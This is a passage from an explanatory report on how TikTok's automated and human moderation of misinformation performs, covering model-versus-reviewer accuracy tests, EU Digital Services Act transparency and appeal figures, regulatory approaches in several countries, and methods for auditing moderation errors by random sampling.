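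Lynda Ouazar, who moderated for TikTok for three years, told Elton that human moderators protect the public from what the software misses. The Communication Workers Union called the AI replacements immature and pointed out that TikTok made the London announcement shortly before a vote on union recognition. Moderators have jobs at stake, but TikTok's reply that automation already makes 97% of removals doesn't answer their objection, because that figure leaves out everything the software missed. People removed the remaining 3%, about five million videos in the second quarter of 2026, and these may have been the hardest cases.

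### People and models on the same videos

Levi, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *AI vs. Human Moderators*, compared six vision-language models with professional reviewers on 1,500 videos, nearly half of them from TikTok. The test concerned brand safety, which means keeping advertisements away from content that advertisers dislike, and not misinformation. Reviewers and models looked for drugs, alcohol and tobacco, for death, injury and military conflict, and for children's content. These are some of the results:

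| Reviewer | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 (%) | Cost of the test ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98 | 97 | 98 | 974 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 84 | 98 | 91 | 56 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 87 | 95 | 91 | 28 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 92 | 85 | 88 | 25 |
| GPT-4o | 94 | 83 | 87 | 419 |

The F1 scores understate the difference between people and models. The precision and recall figures imply that Gemini 2.0 Flash wrongly flagged about 23% of the harmless videos, while people wrongly flagged about 2%. All six models classified a Japanese video about caffeine addiction as drug content, and two did the same with a lawn-care company's video titled "grass dealer". GPT-4o missed more than a third of the videos it should have flagged in the conflict category.

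The comparison favours the human reviewers, because the correct answers came from them and a senior colleague checked only a sample. If a reviewer's mistake went unnoticed, a model that gave the right answer would be marked wrong. All four researchers work for Zefr, a company that sells brand-safety measurement to advertisers on TikTok. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may do better.

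Misinformation would be harder for both human reviewers and models to judge. A reviewer can see a cigarette, but has to look up whether a herbal tea cures diabetes. Human review cost about 65 cents a video in this test. At that price, a platform with 100 million uploads a day would pay $65 million a day to have people check every video, or about $940,000 to check only the 1.4 million flagged in the earlier base-rate example. Both figures would be higher for misinformation, because checking claims takes longer.

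### What the published figures count

*TikTok SA cracks down on harmful content* (Malinga, 2026) reports that TikTok removed 1.13 million videos in South Africa in the last quarter of 2025. It removed 99.9% of these before any user reported them, and 98.4% within 24 hours of posting. Neither percentage measures how many removals were correct or how many violations TikTok missed. Wrongly removing 1,000 honest videos within a minute of upload would raise both percentages, and missing a misleading video that nobody noticed would not affect them.

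Since July 2025, the EU has required platforms to report their figures in a common format, which includes the accuracy, precision and recall of automated moderation. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, examined the first reports in this format, for the second half of 2025. The figures cover all violations:

| Platform | Accuracy (%) | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
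|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 91.8 | 97.6 | 93.8 |
| YouTube, excluding ads | 98.9 | 86.4 | 0.15 |
| Instagram | 100 | 97 | 73 |
| Facebook | 100 | 96 | 52 |

TikTok's 93.8% recall probably isn't the share of all violations on its service that it catches. Social Media Today reports that TikTok's automated systems also acted on 93.8% of violating content without human review in the same period. If the two figures are the same measurement, "recall" here means the share of violations found by TikTok that automated systems handled, which excludes violations that nobody found.

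YouTube's recall figure would mean that its automated systems catch about one in 670 violations. Either they catch almost none, or YouTube counted differently from the other platforms. For ads, it reported a recall above 99.9%. Its accuracy of 98.9% is not reassuring, because most videos break no rules and a system can score well while missing most violations.

Changes in definition also make it hard to follow one company over time. TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) gives 99.2% accuracy for the first half of 2025, compared with 91.8% for the second half in the new format. EU removals rose from 27.8 million to about 112 million, but Mobile Marketing Reads notes that the later total includes comments. In the first half of 2026, TikTok removed about 104 million items, 94.1% of them without human review.

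### One in five misinformation removals reversed

TikTok's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* report gives separate appeal figures for misinformation and two related policies. These are the EU totals for the second half of 2025:

| Policy | Videos removed | Appeals | Decisions reversed | Reversals as share of removals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 218,163 | 62,111 | 45,307 | 20.8 |
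| Civic and election integrity | 26,615 | 5,888 | 4,637 | 17.4 |
| Edited media and AI-generated content | 170,680 | 37,409 | 32,783 | 19.2 |

TikTok reversed about 2.6% of its decisions across all violations in the first half of 2026. The rate for misinformation was eight times as high, because uploaders appealed more often (28% of removals, compared with 5%) and won more often (73% of appeals, compared with 51%). Overall precision can therefore be high even when precision for misinformation is much lower, because misinformation makes up a small part of the total.

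The 20.8% is not an exact error rate. Uploaders have 180 days to appeal, so some of the reversals are for videos removed in the previous period. TikTok doesn't say whether a model or a person made the original decisions. A moderator may also sometimes restore a video that did break the rules.

The larger problem is that appeals miss many mistakes. Reversals depend on three things:

reversal rate = true error rate × share of wronged uploaders who appeal × share of those who win

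If half of the wronged uploaders appealed and all of them won, a reversal rate of 20.8% would mean that about 42% of removals were mistakes. Nobody knows what shares of wronged uploaders actually appeal and win, but they differ between countries. In Germany, uploaders appealed against 34% of misinformation removals and won 73% of those appeals. In France, they appealed against 20% and won 84%. French uploaders may win more often because they appeal only when they have a strong case, leaving other mistakes unchallenged.

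TikTok removed 2,044 ads for misinformation in the EU in the same six months and recorded no appeals. An error rate based only on successful appeals would therefore be zero for these ads, however many of those removals were mistaken.

The table also leaves out videos that TikTok left up but kept out of its For You feed, because the company publishes appeal data only for removed videos. Misleading videos that TikTok missed don't appear either. A person who reports one can contest TikTok's decision to leave it up, but Science Feedback and Maldita.es did so without success.

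### What the Digital Services Act requires

Most of these figures exist because of the EU's Digital Services Act. The act doesn't make misinformation illegal or define what is false. It regulates how platforms enforce the law and their own rules, and its main tools for correcting mistakes are these:

| Tool | What the platform must do |
|---|---|
| Reasons | Tell the uploader why it removed or demoted a video and whether it used automation, and send a record to a public database |
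| Accuracy figures | Publish error rates for automated moderation; the largest platforms must do so for each official EU language |
| Appeals | Accept complaints for at least six months, and not decide them by automated means alone |
| Outside dispute bodies | Cooperate with certified bodies that review its decisions, although their rulings are not binding |
| Risk assessment | If it is among the largest platforms, assess risks such as harm to elections or public health every year, and pay for an independent audit |
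| Researcher access | If it is among the largest platforms, give qualified researchers access to data |

TikTok says human moderators review all appeals about removed videos. This gives an uploader a second opinion that doesn't come from the same model, but only if the moderator has enough time and evidence to form one.

#### Reasons without the video

Eight large platforms sent 630 million statements of reasons to the EU database in the second half of 2025. The statements don't identify the videos, and the counts are unreliable. In the database, Trujillo and colleagues found 169 million actions that TikTok took on its own initiative under its terms of service, but the company's report gives 259 million. TikTok submitted nothing on 36 days, and its median delay was 17.6 days, although the law requires submission "without undue delay".

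TikTok and YouTube also reported accuracy by country instead of language. If a model often misjudges Hungarian videos posted in Romania, for example, readers can't tell that from the Romanian average.

#### Outside dispute bodies

Dispute bodies often overturn platforms' decisions. According to eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*, they reviewed more than 1,800 cases in one period and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the disputes they resolved. One of them, Appeals Centre Europe, overturned more than three-quarters of decisions between November 2024 and August 2025. But that figure includes cases the platform lost by default because it never sent the content, according to Tech Buzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes*.

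A later report separates out the cases the centre actually reviewed, though for hate speech rather than misinformation. The centre overturned 83% of TikTok's decisions to leave reported hate speech online and 58% of YouTube's, according to the news report *EU moderation watchdog says social media giants hate taking down hate speech*. These percentages are not error rates, because people choose which disputes to bring. The bodies also handle few cases. The 1,800 disputes cover several platforms, while TikTok alone received more than 62,000 misinformation appeals in six months.

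#### Risk reports and researchers

Scott and Jahangir (2026) point out in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that the yearly risk assessments and audits don't establish whether platforms keep users safe. But auditors can contradict a company. FTI Consulting rejected Pornhub's reasons for not checking visitors' ages throughout its site, and rated the pornography site non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row.

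TikTok received 207 applications from the EU for its research tools in the second half of 2025. It accepted 130 and rejected 57. The tools provide public information such as captions, comments and like counts, so they are of little use for finding wrongful removals. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok and Meta had not given researchers adequate access even to public data, and that Meta's system for contesting moderation decisions did not meet legal requirements, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*.

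#### Enforcement in 2026

The Commission's recent action against TikTok concerns design and child safety more than mistaken verdicts. IDPC's *European Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act* (2026), a notice from Malta's data protection regulator, reports that on 24 July 2026 the Commission sent TikTok preliminary findings that minors' accounts were not safe enough. In November the Commission told TikTok to change its For You feed because the recommendations could expose children and vulnerable users to harmful content. TikTok called those findings "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026).

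Changes to the feed could also reduce exposure to misleading videos, but neither case examines whether TikTok's models classify those videos correctly. The Commission has fined other companies under the act, including the marketplace AliExpress, which it fined €550 million over illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products.

### Who decides what is false?

Other countries give uploaders fewer rights or give governments more power. In the United States, the First Amendment protects most false statements from government punishment, and federal law gives uploaders no general right to an explanation or an appeal. A separate company has run TikTok there since January 2026 and publishes its own enforcement reports. The second report covers April to June (Hutchinson, 2026, *TikTok US shares Q2 account enforcement data*).

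Some American politicians regard the EU's Digital Services Act as a threat to free speech. In the House Judiciary Committee's *The Foreign Censorship Threat Part II* (2026), committee staff accuse the European Commission of weaponising the act, as part of an investigation into whether foreign rules lead companies to censor speech in the United States. The act doesn't let the Commission declare a particular video false, but a company that fears a large fine for failing to reduce risks may remove more than the law requires.

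The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 focuses on illegal content and protecting children, and leaves most lawful misinformation to the platforms' own rules. It also makes it a crime to send a message known to be false with intent to cause non-trivial harm.

In 2023, the Indian government gave itself the power to set up a fact-checking unit for claims about its own work. Platforms that left up posts the unit had marked as false risked losing their legal protection. The Bombay High Court struck down the rule in 2024 after critics, including the comedian Kunal Kamra, argued that it made the government the judge in its own case.

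Chinese law requires platforms to stop users from spreading rumours that disturb public order. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for what they called false comments after he warned colleagues about the illness later named Covid-19. The authorities later withdrew the reprimand. A moderation model can repeat this kind of mistake. For example, annotators following the labelling rules of the FakeSV test set could not have marked a video of his warning as real until an official news report confirmed it.

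### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

#### Human review of uncertain cases

Sending doubtful videos to people makes sense because their mistakes differ from the model's. Google's experiment with text comments supports combining the two, because reviewers became more accurate when a model highlighted relevant passages. One person's opinion may still not be enough. For the test set of TikTok's audio model, Ye and colleagues collected at least three independent labels for each video and up to six for ambiguous ones. Those videos showed sex or violence, and a disputed medical claim could need more opinions, including at least one from somebody who knows the subject.

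#### Professional fact-checks

TikTok's European fact-checking partners cover 23 official languages. In experiments with more than 14,000 Americans, Cameron Martel and David Rand (2024) found that fact-checkers' warning labels reduced belief in false headlines by about 28% and sharing by about 25%. Even people who distrusted fact-checkers believed and shared the labelled headlines less.

The survey used headlines, not short videos in a feed. Fact-checkers also need time, so they can't be the first defence against a rumour about an explosion that happened the same morning. A model can extend their work by finding copies of claims they have already checked, as long as a person confirms each match.

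#### Crowd notes

In 2025 TikTok began testing Footnotes in the United States, which lets approved users write short notes that add context to a video and rate one another's notes. TikTok shows a note only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. X's Community Notes, the best-studied system of this kind, describes each rating roughly as follows:

rating = average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

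The system learns the viewpoints from past ratings. If only people on one side like a note, their shared viewpoint explains their ratings, and the note's helpfulness stays low. If both sides like it, their viewpoints can't explain the agreement, so its helpfulness rises until it passes the threshold for publication. This makes it harder for one group to promote a biased note, but it can also keep a correct note hidden because one side rejects it.

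Isaac Slaughter and colleagues (2025) found that once a post on X had a note, it was reposted 46% less than similar posts without one. Over a post's whole lifetime, the reduction was only about 12%, because most of the sharing had happened before the note appeared. The effect could differ on TikTok, where the feed shows videos to strangers without anyone reposting them, but how quickly a note appears probably matters at least as much there.

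#### Reduced reach

Keeping a doubtful video out of the feed works immediately and does less damage than removal if the verdict is wrong. But such mistakes are hard to count, because a video with few views may just have failed to interest people. TikTok could make them visible by reporting appeals and reversals for demoted videos, as it already does for removed ones.

There is little evidence on how reduced reach affects what people believe. To measure this effect, a platform could randomly delay the restriction for some low-risk videos, then ask viewers of the delayed and immediately restricted videos whether they believe the claims. The test would have to exclude dangerous claims, such as advice to stop taking insulin.

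### Auditing a random sample

Appeals, reports and crowd notes depend on somebody noticing a problem. An auditor who draws videos at random can also find mistakes that nobody noticed, but needs access to every video users uploaded, including those the platform has removed.

Measuring precision is fairly easy. In the base-rate example, the platform flags 1,445,000 videos a day, and 31% of them are misleading. If fact-checkers labelled a random sample of 2,000 flagged videos, the sampling error would be about two percentage points in either direction.

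Recall is much harder to measure. The same platform misses 50,000 misleading videos among 98.6 million unflagged ones. A random sample of 10,000 unflagged videos would contain about five of them. Finding five would be consistent with 16,000 to 115,000 missed videos, so recall could be anywhere from 80% to 97%.

The auditor can learn more from the same amount of work by sampling some groups more heavily and weighting the results by the size of each group. Suppose half of the missed videos are among the 1% of unflagged uploads with the highest scores. A sample of 5,000 from this group would contain about 127 misleading videos, enough for a good estimate of that half. Another 5,000 from the remaining 97.6 million uploads would probably contain only one or two, so the estimate for videos the model confidently misjudged would still be poor. The auditor would need a much larger sample there, or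 other ways of finding candidates, such as user reports and a second model that makes different mistakes.

Reviewers should label the videos without knowing what the platform decided, and record separately whether each one is misleading and whether it breaks the rules. For breaking news, they should note what evidence was available when the platform acted, so that auditors can distinguish careless verdicts from those that only later evidence showed to be wrong.

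The EU already has a legal route for such an audit. Since October 2025, researchers approved by national regulators have been able to request non-public data from the largest platforms to study systemic risks. An audit of wrongful removals would also require the platform to keep removed videos long enough for researchers to examine them, while protecting the privacy of the people who posted them.
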